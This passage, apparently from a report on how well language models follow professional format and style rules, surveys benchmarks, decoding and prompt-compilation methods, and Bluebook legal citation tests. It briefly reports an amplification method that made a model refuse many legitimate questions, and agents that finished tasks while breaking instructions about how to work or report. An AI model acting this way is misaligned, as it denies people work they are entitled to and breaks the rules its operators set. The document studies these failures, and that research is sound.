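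Many of the inverted instructions also conflict with a model's training more than professional conventions do. Some ask for false answers, which post-training strongly discourages and which defeat the purpose of an assistant. A rule against bullet points opposes only a stylistic preference, and the pretraining data contains many documents without bullet points. The overall score therefore probably understates how well a model would follow an ordinary rule about form.

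### Newer models and ordinary format rules

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives scores for newer models: 80.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for ByteDance's own Seed1.8 and 70.2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Differences of a few points between the reports may come from changes in the testing, because GPT-5's score also rose to 78.9, higher than either of its scores in the original paper. This makes the apparent progress since o3 harder to judge. Neither model card breaks the scores down by type of instruction.

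Models do better on tests that are closer to professional rules. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, would adopt a requested format. Each did so on at least 18 of 20 prompts. Without the request, none used the format more than five times in 20, so the request did change their behavior.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of habit more directly in *ReFormBench*. They first had each model answer a question without formatting instructions and recorded which of 66 formatting features appeared. A later rule counts as opposing the model's habit if it forbids a feature that appeared or requires one that did not. A ban on lists can therefore oppose one model's habit and agree with another's.

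When Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, received one rule at a time, it followed 86.8 percent of the rules that opposed its habits and 91.3 percent of those that agreed with them. The gap of 4.5 points is small, and habit may not explain all of it, because the rules that agree with a habit include easy ones that ban things the model was not going to write. The researchers had removed the easiest instructions, so both figures are probably lower than in ordinary use.

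An agency needs the model to follow the same rule in every document. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating each opposing rule in several prompts about the same question, alongside two other rules that varied. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did best of the ten models, following 80.2 percent of the repeated rules every time they appeared. The figures were 78.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 63.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.8 for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Even Kimi K3 therefore broke about a fifth of the rules at least once, though some of those failures may be due to the number of rules in each prompt.

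A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better with a standing reminder to list the explicit rules, plan a minimal structure, leave out anything not requested, and check the answer before giving it. The share of answers that satisfied all three of their rules rose from 52.8 to 65.2 percent.

Habit has the same effect in programming tasks. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 leading models on 256 rules, and every model did worse on the rules that opposed its defaults. Models also followed rules in system prompts, project files and user messages better than rules in tool descriptions. An agency that wants to override a habit should therefore put its rules in the system prompt or the request.

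### How much depends on model size

Some agencies will want a small model that runs on their own computers, so that client records never leave the building. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, published in July 2026, suggests that this choice can cause problems. In the study, five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each did three kinds of task, first normally and then with a changed instruction: pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

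A model that gets a question wrong under the normal instruction may not know the answer, so its response to the changed instruction is hard to interpret. The study's failure rate leaves such questions out:

failure rate = P(usual answer under the changed instruction | correct under the normal instruction)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when told to answer wrongly, still gives the correct answer to 60 of those 80. Its failure rate is 60 / 80, or 75 percent. The table shows the results for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

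| Parameters | Pick a wrong answer (school reading tests) | Reverse the sentiment (movie reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest model answered 70 percent of the reading questions correctly and still gave nearly all of those correct answers when told not to. The low failure rates for small models in arithmetic are much less informative. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems, so its failure rate is based on just those few. The rise at 27 billion parameters is more reliable, because that model solved 97 percent of the problems.

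Wording made a large difference for mid-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so one wording must have worked almost every time and another must have failed most of the time. An agency that sees a mid-sized model ignore a rule should try rephrasing the rule before looking for another model.

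The experiment may exaggerate the problem for professional writing. All five models had thinking switched off, and they had to give wrong or altered answers to familiar questions, which conflicts with their habits more than changing a date format does. The models also came from a single family. Still, the smallest models failed so often that an agency should test a small model on its own rules before relying on it.

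### Agents that do the task but break the rule

Many systems now use models as agents, giving them tools and letting them work through a task in steps. *MultiVerse*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by Google researchers and others, tests agents on 35 simulated services, including email, calendars and payment systems. In some tasks, the agent must also follow instructions about how to work or report, such as a prescribed format for its final message. The benchmark scores compliance with these instructions separately from the task.

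Twelve models attempted the tasks, each under five different control programs. In 30.6 percent of the failures on tasks with such instructions, the agent completed the requested action, such as sending an email or moving a meeting, and failed only because it broke an instruction. A test that checked only the action would have counted these failures as successes. The share is probably lower in ordinary work, because the designers chose the instructions to cause failures.

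The researchers sorted the instructions into nine categories. Besides the rules on content and format, which are the closest to binding conventions, the models most often broke instructions about when to ask for clarification and which procedures to follow. GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1 percent of the instructions about clarification, the lowest rate of any model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the order of actions. DeepSeek V4 Flash broke instructions at the highest rate in all nine categories. Because models had different weaknesses, an overall score is not enough to choose one for a job that depends on one kind of rule.

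### Amplifying the system prompt

Because instructions usually do have some effect, one remedy is to make that effect stronger. Dong and colleagues do this with *contrastive decoding*. At each step, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The method computes the logits twice, once with the agency's system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def). It then exaggerates the difference:

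p = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

The setting α (alpha) controls the strength. At zero, the model writes as it normally would with the agency's prompt.

Suppose the housing note has reached "visited Ms. R. at home on", and only two tokens are possible. The logits here are invented:

| Next token | With the agency's prompt | With the default prompt | Combined, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2026" | 2 | 0 | 2 + (2 − 0) = 4 |
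| "March" | 2 | 3 | 2 + (2 − 3) = 1 |

With the agency's prompt alone, the two logits are equal and each token has a probability of 50 percent. After the adjustment, the logit for "2026" is 3 higher than the other, which gives "2026" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95 percent. The agency's prompt had already moved the model toward the right format, and the method moved it further.

The method can also do harm. Its formula is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability under the agency's prompt by (p_sys / p_def)^α. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 90 percent under both prompts, while an odd one rises from 0.01 percent under the default prompt to 1 percent under the agency's. At α = 1, the sensible token's weight stays at 0.90, but the odd token's becomes 0.01 × 100 = 1, which makes it more likely than the sensible one.

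Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On IFEval, setting α to 1 raised strict accuracy by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points, but with α at 2, four of the five models scored lower than with no amplification. The method also made one model less sensitive to the wording of the rules. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, that model's accuracy ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 percent without amplification and from 65.0 to 68.6 percent with α at 1.

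The results most relevant to register come from a test in which models had to write like people of different ages. The researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates a text's grade level from word and sentence length. Without amplification, Qwen 2.5 14B missed the target by an average of 3.4 grades. The error fell to 2.1 grades with α at 1 and to 1.8 with α at 2. All five models improved, but none matched the target closely, and grade level is only a small part of a professional register.

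Both the gains and the side effects were larger when the instruction opposed helpfulness itself. When the prompt restricted a model to one subject, the small Llama 3.1 refused only 17.9 percent of ordinary questions on other subjects. Setting α to 1 raised refusals to 60.6 percent but lowered acceptance of legitimate questions from 98.9 to 72.5 percent. The method worked better when the researchers contrasted the instruction with a description of the unwanted behavior, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, instead of with the default prompt. With α at 3, Llama then refused 62.8 percent of the off-topic questions and still accepted 96.2 percent of the legitimate ones. For case notes, the equivalent would be to contrast the template with a prompt for a chatty summary full of bullet points, though the researchers didn't test this.

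The method roughly doubles the computation. It also requires access to the logits, so an agency could use it with an open model but generally not with a commercial chatbot. The method can't supply a rule that the prompt leaves out.

### Describing a profession's register

Much of a profession's register is unwritten, so there may be no list of rules to put in the prompt. One solution is to have a model derive a description of the register from existing documents. Healey (2026) did this for investment research in *Corpus-Derived Style Templates Improve LLM Financial Research Q&A*. Healey works at Aiera, which sells AI products for the finance industry, and so has a commercial interest in the result.

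Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about 12,800 research documents and described the sentence structure, presentation of figures in the text, expressions of uncertainty and use of technical terms in each. Claude Opus 4.8 then merged the descriptions into one template for the system prompt. To test the template, a model answered 100 questions with and without it, using the same source excerpts each time. Even without the template, the prompt included an instruction to write structured prose instead of lists, so the removal of bullet points was not counted as an effect of the template.

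A judge model compared the answers without being told which was which. With Opus 4.8 writing, the template won 76 comparisons, lost 8 and tied the rest. The template helped the smaller Haiku 4.5 less, winning 62.6 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Judge models from three other companies also preferred the template, so the result does not depend on Claude models favoring Claude output.

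These results show that judges preferred the answers, but not that the answers sounded like professional research. Healey asked the judges which answer was more accurate, complete and clear, and no human took part in the evaluation. The template also contained financial terms, formulas and advice on analysis, which could have improved the answers without changing their style. In Healey's second experiment, separate templates for 30 topics did no better than the general one, and with Opus 4.8 they did significantly worse.

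When a profession has a written style guide, a model can extract the rules from it. Graça, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) tested this for translation in *Automated Information Extraction and Template Filling from Client Style Guides*. Two of them work at TransPerfect, a translation company that owns the translation models they tested. They used GPT-4o to turn a client's guides, most about ten pages long, into system prompts of about 1,500 tokens.

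GPT-4o invented no rules, but it left out an average of 12 per guide, which a person then had to add. The missing rules were often client-specific rules that contradicted general norms. A model most needs to see these because it will probably follow the general norm otherwise. But when a prompt listed only the client's exceptions, the translation models applied those and neglected ordinary grammar, so the researchers added a fixed reminder to follow the normal rules of the language.

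Two models then used the corrected prompts to translate 28 sets of product descriptions into seven languages. In 18.4 percent of comparisons, the annotator judged that both had followed the guide badly. The models often translated product names that should have stayed in the original language, and in German they sometimes used formal address where the client wanted informal. Each language had only one annotator, so these results are rough.

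An agency that extracts its rules this way should compare the result with the original guide line by line. If the date rule was left out of the prompt, a draft containing "March 9, 2026" would look like the model's habit overriding the rule, and adding emphasis to the prompt would not fix it.

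## Following many rules at once

The housing agency's template has six rules, but a real specification can have dozens. Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, wrote 75 test prompts based on professional work and grades the answers on 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. With that many rules, a model can follow nearly all of them in each document and still rarely produce a document that follows every one.

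### The arithmetic of a strict score

Suppose that a model keeps or breaks each rule independently of the others. The strict score is then the product of the rates for the individual rules:

strict score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model that keeps each of twenty rules 97 percent of the time keeps all twenty in 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, of its drafts. The product falls quickly as rules accumulate:

| Rate for each rule | 6 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules |
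|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 83% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The model would have to follow each rule about 99.7 percent of the time for 95 percent of its drafts to follow all twenty. At that rate, it would break any given rule in about three of every thousand drafts, so a trial of fifty drafts would usually contain no violations of that rule.

Real failures are rarely independent. With twenty rules and a per-rule score of 97 percent, the strict score would be 97 percent if the same 3 percent of drafts broke every rule. It would be 40 percent if no draft broke more than one rule, because 60 percent of the drafts would then contain a failure.

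How often a model follows a rule can also change when other rules are added. An agency therefore has to test the whole specification together, rather than test each rule alone and multiply the results.

### A growing list of keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measures how the per-rule score changes as the number of rules grows. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words from US company filings. A program then searches the report for each exact word.

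When given a list of 500 words to include, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly every word until the list reached 150 words or more, then declined, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily as the list grew. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped early, and models with this pattern leveled off at 7 to 15 percent. On long lists, most errors were words left out entirely, and few were near misses such as "accountable" for "accountability".

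Reasoning models took longer to achieve their accuracy as the number of keywords grew. OpenAI's o4-mini took 12 seconds with 10 keywords and 436 seconds with 250. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, and its reports became less coherent.

Newer models do far better. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reran the test and found that current models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, then lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on the 5,000-word list, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750.

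Even a report that included 99 percent of 5,000 keywords would miss about 50, so the strict score would still be close to zero. Keyword rules are also unusually easy to follow, because each word can go anywhere in the report and including "revenue" doesn't make it harder to include "logistics". A ban on interpretation, by contrast, applies to every sentence under its heading. Arize's result shows that recent models can keep track of thousands of items, but it is weak evidence that they could follow thousands of varied rules.

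The evidence on how to order the rules is mixed. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke later rules more often than earlier ones, especially with 150 to 200 rules, but the bias shrank on longer lists. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with up to 20 realistic writing rules and found that some did better on rules near the start, while others did better on rules near the end. An agency could put its most important rules first, but it would have to test whether this helps its own model.

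### Rules that interfere with each other

Varied rules can get in each other's way. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, built prompts from a pool of 22 rules that a program can check. The rules cover format, length, word choice, structure, reasoning sections and content. Each prompt contained between 1 and 20 rules, drawn at random, and asked for advice on some question. These are the per-rule scores:

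| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

Part of this fall comes from the design. Anand and Chattaraj list 15 pairs of rules that no writer could satisfy together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Nine of the pairs include a rule that the whole answer must be valid JSON, a data format that leaves no room for markdown headings or a separate summary line. The researchers kept these pairs because real prompts can also contain contradictions.

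A random five-rule prompt contains an average of 0.65 pairs of rules that cannot both be followed. If each pair causes one rule to fail, the per-rule score drops by 13 points, about as much as the models' scores fell between one rule and five. When a prompt includes 20 of the 22 rules, at least two must fail, so the strict score is zero for any writer and the best possible per-rule score is 80 to 90 percent. Sonnet's 60 percent looks less poor compared with that maximum, but GPT-5-mini's 20 percent is still very low.

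Models kept following rules about word choice most reliably, while compliance with rules about format and length fell sharply. It fell fastest for the rules requiring JSON output, exactly five bullets, an opening "Answer:" and a closing "Summary:" line. All four appear in the list of rule pairs that cannot both be followed, so it is unclear how much compliance with them would fall if the rules did not conflict.

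Other pairs are possible but still interfere. To find them, Anand and Chattaraj compared how often a model kept both rules with the rate that independence predicts:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

Some of the strongest conflicts for Sonnet were between rules that it almost always kept alone:

| First rule | Second rule | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets | An "Assumptions" section with at least two items | 100% | 100% | 0% |
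| A closing "Summary:" line | A "Confidence:" line | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Exactly three numbered citations | At least two named sources | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| At most 50 words | A "Reasoning" heading before the answer | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A careful writer could satisfy the first pair of rules by putting two of the five bullets under "Assumptions". Sonnet probably wrote five bullets for the advice and then added more for the assumptions. With the second pair, the model may have put the confidence line last, where the summary belonged.

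For Sonnet, about 12 percent of the 216 possible pairs of rules conflicted significantly. But for 42 pairs, the model followed both rules more often than it would if the rules didn't affect each other. For example, a required section can give the model a natural place to cite its sources.

Professional rules can conflict in the same way. For example, Surge AI notes that a US securities disclosure has to report material developments but may not include forward-looking statements without specific legal language. The housing agency's template already requires a fixed closing sentence, so requiring a signature line as well would create a milder conflict. An instruction to put the signature above the closing sentence would resolve it, but when two rules can't both be followed, someone has to decide which one to drop.

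Conflicts don't explain the whole decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts of the three models, but its performance fell the most as rules were added, so the number of rules must have been a problem for it too. Its weakness also depended on the task. When the prompts asked for code, it followed 44 percent of the rules when given twenty, about the same as Sonnet.

### Rules that apply to one section

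Some rules apply only to part of a document. In the housing template, the ban on interpretation covers "Observations" but not "Client statements". *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests this kind of nesting with 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. Prompts at depth 0 have rules only for the whole answer. Depth 1 adds rules for sections, depth 2 adds rules for parts of those sections, and so on.

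A program checks each rule only within its own part of the answer. If it can't find a section, every rule inside that section fails too. These are the strict scores:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Four other models scored 4 percent or less at depth 3. Most specifications are probably shallower than that. Mao and Chen looked at 606 prompts that prescribed a format, all from real software. About two thirds had some nesting, but only 25 reached depth 3. The steep drop from depth 0 to depth 1 therefore matters most.

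Failures at depth 1 tended to occur together. GPT-5.5 followed 59.8 percent of individual rules at that depth. If failures were independent, its strict score would be 36 percent even with only two rules per prompt, but it was 49.3 percent. The scoring method explains much of this clustering, because one missing section can fail many rules. Such scoring is realistic for software that reads a case note into separate fields, but a supervisor reading the same note would see one wrong heading and could still judge the text below it.

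Depth may not be the only cause of the decline. Between depths 1 and 3, GPT-5.5's strict score fell while its per-rule score rose to 66.9 percent. One would expect this if deeper prompts simply contained more rules, and Mao and Chen don't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of rules.

Four of the five hardest types of rule involved counting, such as writing an exact number of characters. GPT-5.5 passed at least 90 percent of the tests for each of those four, but only 82.4 percent for the fifth, which was choosing a value from a fixed list. Agency forms routinely use such lists, for instance to record a tenant's status.

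### Small changes to the prompt

A specification that works in testing may fail when a caseworker phrases the request differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* with IFEval++, which adds nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three of the variants rephrase the prompt, three add another compatible rule, and three change a detail such as the required number of words. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

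GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4 percent of them, a relative drop of 18.3 percent. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop of the 46 models, 61.8 percent, from 58.0 to 22.2 percent. It is a tiny model that few agencies would consider for professional documents.

Some drop is inevitable because the original prompt is one of the ten, and each variant is another chance to fail. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1 percent of the time, it would have passed all ten in only 66 percent of cases. Instead, its failures clustered in certain cases, so an agency could find many of them in advance by testing variants of its own requests.

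Rephrasing did the least harm to most models. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased versions in 90.4 percent of cases, compared with 86.5 percent for the versions with an added rule. The program did not check the added rule, so the model lost points only for breaking the original ones. Adding a rule to a specification can therefore make a model break a rule it used to follow, so the agency should retest every rule after each change.

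Testing whether a model follows a prompt is more reliable than asking it beforehand. Dong and colleagues had two small Qwen models rate their confidence that they would follow a prompt, and the ratings predicted success barely better than chance.

### Order and prohibitions in business use

Many benchmark rules, such as a ban on commas, are rare in professional work. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025, on 2,470 business tasks. No model averaged above 75 percent across its six categories.

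One category tests whether a model follows steps in order. Acting as a support agent, the model has to collect 10 to 15 pieces of information from a customer, asking one question per turn in a fixed order. Success rates ranged from 47.8 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 76.3 percent for GPT-4.1. This simple task fails often because small error rates compound. If a conversation has 12 or 13 independent steps, those results correspond to success rates of about 94 and 98 percent per step. The same model also played the customer, so some of the failures may have come from that role.

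Overall, prohibitions were no harder to follow than requirements. Five models did better at leaving out forbidden content than at including required content, five did worse, and GPT-4.1 scored 94.5 percent on both. GPT-4.1 was also the judge for these two categories, so it may have scored its own answers too high.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally do better, and the reasoning version had the higher average in all three pairs they compared. Most of that advantage came from sorting tables. On output format, the category closest to a document template, the reasoning version did worse in every pair. The difference was small in two pairs, but in the third, Qwen3-235B scored 39.9 percent with reasoning and 65.6 percent without. An agency should therefore test both versions before paying for the slower one.

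The benchmark tests each category separately, so its scores probably overstate how well these models would do on a specification that combines them.

### Checking a draft and rewriting it

One remedy is to check the first draft for broken rules and have a model rewrite it to fix them. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tests several versions of this on IFEval-style prompts with two to ten rules. The version that uses the least compute has a judge model find the broken rules, then asks for one rewrite. The most effective version, "Best-of-N", asks for five rewrites and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

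With ten rules, Best-of-N raised the per-rule score of Llama 3.3 70B from 66 to 70 percent. With two rules, the largest gain was 7 points, for a Mixtral model. A third method, which rewrites the draft separately for each broken rule and then merges the results, used much more computation for a small gain. Telling the model why its draft had broken each rule made the repairs slightly worse.

These gains are too small to produce many compliant documents. If a model followed each rule 70 percent of the time and its failures were independent, it would follow all ten rules in only about 3 percent of documents. Elder and colleagues tested only older open models, and stronger models start from a much better draft. Rewriting can also damage the content. With ten rules, 7 of 538 answers stopped addressing the question after the rewrite.

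The judge was right about 73 percent of the time, which limited the results. When the researchers replaced it with a program that made no mistakes, the same method reached 75 percent instead of 70. This more than doubled the gain without changing the model that wrote the text.

As drafts improve, a larger share of a fallible judge's flags are false. Suppose a model keeps each of twenty rules 97 percent of the time, and the judge is right 90 percent of the time about both kept and broken rules. The average draft has 0.6 broken rules, of which the judge catches 0.54. But the judge also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 19.4 kept rules, or 1.94. Almost four out of five flags are false, and acting on them means changing text that was already correct.

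If rewriting stops when a lenient judge passes a note, the errors the judge missed stay in the note, which now has a record of having passed a check. An agency should therefore use a judge only for rules that a program can't check, and run the program again after every rewrite in case fixing one violation has introduced another.

Discarding failed drafts with a program, instead of repairing them, helped small models considerably in Dong and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-4B with three drafts per prompt did better on IFEval++ than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model they tested, did with one. The benefit leveled off at around twelve drafts.

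### Scoring a specification for conflicts

Elder and colleagues also propose a way to find difficult combinations of rules before anyone uses them. A model answers the same question several times with each pair of rules, and a program counts how often it breaks at least one of the two. For a set of n rules, the conflict score is:

conflict score = (sum of c_ij over all ordered pairs) / n

Here c_ij is the failure count for rules i and j. The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, and the researchers take this as a sign that conflict contributes to the decline in compliance. But each rule has one partner in a set of two and nine in a set of ten. Dividing by the number of partners gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the score rose because there were more pairs, not because the average pair was harder to follow.

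The score also doesn't distinguish a conflict from a difficult rule. If a model often miscounts words, every pair that includes a word count will score badly, even if the two rules are unrelated. Anand and Chattaraj's measure avoids this by subtracting the result expected if the rules were independent. An agency could still use the conflict score to compare two versions of a specification with the same number of rules.

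### Compiling a long prompt

Another remedy is to clean up the rules before giving them to the model. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each random list as a numbered checklist. It grouped the rules by type, merged any that overlapped, stated which rule takes priority in a conflict, and added a final reminder to verify every item. An agency would run this step once per specification and could reuse the result for every document.

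The rewrite helped weaker models most. Across prompts with 8 to 20 rules, it raised the per-rule score by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet's score fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In a smaller test with 20 rules, Claude Opus lost 2.0 points and Gemini Pro lost 1.0, while GPT-5.5 gained 4.0.

Just reordering the rules or padding the prompt barely helped the two weaker models, so the rewriting itself seems to have caused their gains. Even with those gains, GPT-5-mini broke about two thirds of its rules when there were 20. The study also started from unorganized lists, so a specification that a competent person has already organized would probably gain less.

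A compiler can also introduce errors. If it rewords the housing template's closing sentence to make it clearer, every later note will contain the wrong wording. It also decides which rule to follow when two conflict, although a model has no authority to waive a binding convention. Anand and Chattaraj suggest a future version that would drop the lower-priority rule and report the omission. An agency can already ask for a list of conflicts and have the people responsible for the rules settle them before any model drafts a note.

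## Legal citation and court documents

American lawyers follow *The Bluebook: A Uniform System of Citation*, which at more than 500 pages is far longer than any of these test prompts. It prescribes how to cite court decisions, statutes, books and almost every other kind of source. The student-edited law reviews at Columbia, Harvard, Penn and Yale publish it jointly. Many law schools teach it, and courts and law reviews rely on it, according to LLRX's *YIKES! The Bluebook's Generative AI Is Flawed* (2026). Its Bluepages cover court documents, while its Whitepages cover law-review articles and have more elaborate rules about typeface.

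The manual is an unusually clean test of rule following because its rules are public, most citations have one correct form that a program can check, and courts sometimes penalize errors. In a 2024 case, a federal court in Ohio could not find a decision the lawyers had cited because they had left out its full date. The court admonished them and warned that it would disregard future case citations without exact page numbers.

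The better-known penalties involving AI are for citing cases that do not exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (invented or false material), 1,264 of them from 2026. Correct formatting does not prevent these errors. A database lookup can reveal an invented citation or a wrong case name, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains, but someone has to check the opinion itself to find other errors. The citation tests below supply the facts about each source and grade only the form of the citation.

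### The parts of a citation

A lawyer might cite one Supreme Court opinion like this: *Albright v. Oliver*, 510 U.S. 266, 278 (1994) (Ginsburg, J., concurring).

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Albright v. Oliver* | The two parties, without first names |
| 510 U.S. 266 | The case begins on page 266 of volume 510 of *United States Reports* |
| 278 | The passage the writer relies on is on page 278 |
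| (1994) | The year; the name of the court is unnecessary because this series covers only the Supreme Court |
| (Ginsburg, J., concurring) | The passage comes from Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion |

For a lower court, the writer adds an abbreviation such as "7th Cir." before the year. If a higher court later reversed the decision, the writer has to include that too. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl, 2025) gives an example of a model shortening "rev'd on other grounds" to "rev'd". The full phrase means that the higher court reversed for a different reason, so the cited point may still be good law, but the shortened version makes the case look useless.

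A citation can also begin with a *signal*, a word that shows how strongly the source supports the claim. No signal means direct support, while "see" means that the reader has to draw an inference. Even experts don't always agree on the right signal, so this part of the Bluebook requires judgment.

The correct typeface for a case name depends on the document. Court filings italicize it. Law-review footnotes use ordinary type for the name in a full citation and italicize only the shortened form in later footnotes.

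### Six models working from memory

In the 2025 version of the study, five models wrote correct citations on 69 to 74 percent of 866 tasks, not counting errors in italics. The 2026 version, by Dahl and Martínez, has 2,058 tasks and stricter grading. Each task describes a source in plain language, and the model must cite it correctly, using tags to mark italics and small capitals. The expert answers for practitioner citations come from textbook exercises, and those for law-review citations come from footnotes published in the *Harvard Law Review*. A program accepts a citation only if it matches the expert answer exactly, apart from trivial differences in spacing and punctuation characters.

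In 914 of the tasks the model writes a whole citation, and in the other 1,144 it fills in a missing part. The main score covers only whole citations and weights each type of source by how often the *Harvard Law Review* cites it. On this measure, the six models averaged 42.6 percent:

| Model | Court documents | Law reviews | Overall | Overall, ignoring typeface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.5% | 42.1% | 51% | 62% |
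| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.6% | 34.8% | 49% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.9% | 30.0% | 46% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.2% | 24.0% | 44% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 18.1% | 42% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.5% | 16.0% | 23% | 44% |

The exact range was 22.7 to 51.3 percent. The ranking depends heavily on the scoring. Kimi K3 comes first if typeface doesn't count, and Grok 4.5 comes first, with 55.3 percent, if all 2,058 tasks count equally.

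On average, the models got 57.7 percent of court-document citations right but only 27.5 percent of law-review citations. Much of this gap comes from typeface. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 76 percent of basic case citations correctly for court documents and none for law reviews, but it got 79 percent of law-review short forms right. A model that italicizes every case name would produce this pattern, because italics are correct in court documents and in short forms but wrong in full law-review citations. If Sol did this, it was applying the more common convention where a different one was binding, much like a model that writes "March 9, 2026" in a housing note.

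Only some of the errors are in typeface. Ignoring typeface raises the average to about 61 percent, but a wrong citation still needs an average of 17.4 single-character edits to match the right one.

Accuracy also varied by type of source. The models did best on short-form case citations (72 percent) and printed federal statutes (60 percent), and much worse on court filings (18 percent) and electronic versions of statutes (7 percent). Citations to electronic statutes need details that writers rarely use elsewhere, such as "Lexis+ through 2024 2d Extraordinary Sess." in a citation to a Louisiana code.

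Some correct answers may come from memory of particular cases instead of knowledge of the rules. For the 2025 version, Dahl replaced the page numbers of real cases with random ones. Three of the five models then did worse, although the citation rules had not changed. A lawyer citing a new or obscure decision could therefore get worse results than tests on famous cases suggest.

### A comparison with law students

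Many students compete for places on law reviews by taking "write-on" exams, which test their ability to correct citations. Dahl and Martínez entered an OpenAI reasoning model in the exams of five law reviews. At one school the model placed 131st, and at another it scored below every student who won a place. Dahl and Martínez conclude that AI cannot yet replace human Bluebook editors.

That conclusion rests on a 2025 model, so the exams are weak evidence about current ones. They may also overstate the model's ability, because many of them included proofreading and other edits to the main text, which it did well. It did worse on footnotes, where it sometimes missed citations, left out required edits or invented content. It also struggled to produce italics and small capitals. The single-citation tasks don't test whether a model can find everything that needs correcting, which it must do when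 asked to correct a whole article.

### Four ways to use the same model

Dahl and Martínez then looked for ways to improve the results. They tested four methods on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Correct citations |
|---|---|
| From memory | 42.2% |
| From memory, with reasoning | 47.5% |
| Relevant rules in the prompt | 63.1% |
| Model extracts the facts, code formats them | 78.9% |

For the third method, the researchers chose the relevant Bluebook pages themselves and attached them as PDFs of about 17,000 to 67,000 tokens. An ordinary system would have to search for the right rules and would sometimes miss one, so this test was close to a best case for the method.

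Supplying the rules raised the score by 20.9 points, so not having them must have caused many of the failures. The gains were largest where the model could apply the text directly. The score for citations to legislative documents, for example, rose from 32.6 to 79.1 percent. The score for basic case citations in law-review form rose from zero to 46.1 percent, probably in part because the PDFs contained correctly formatted examples.

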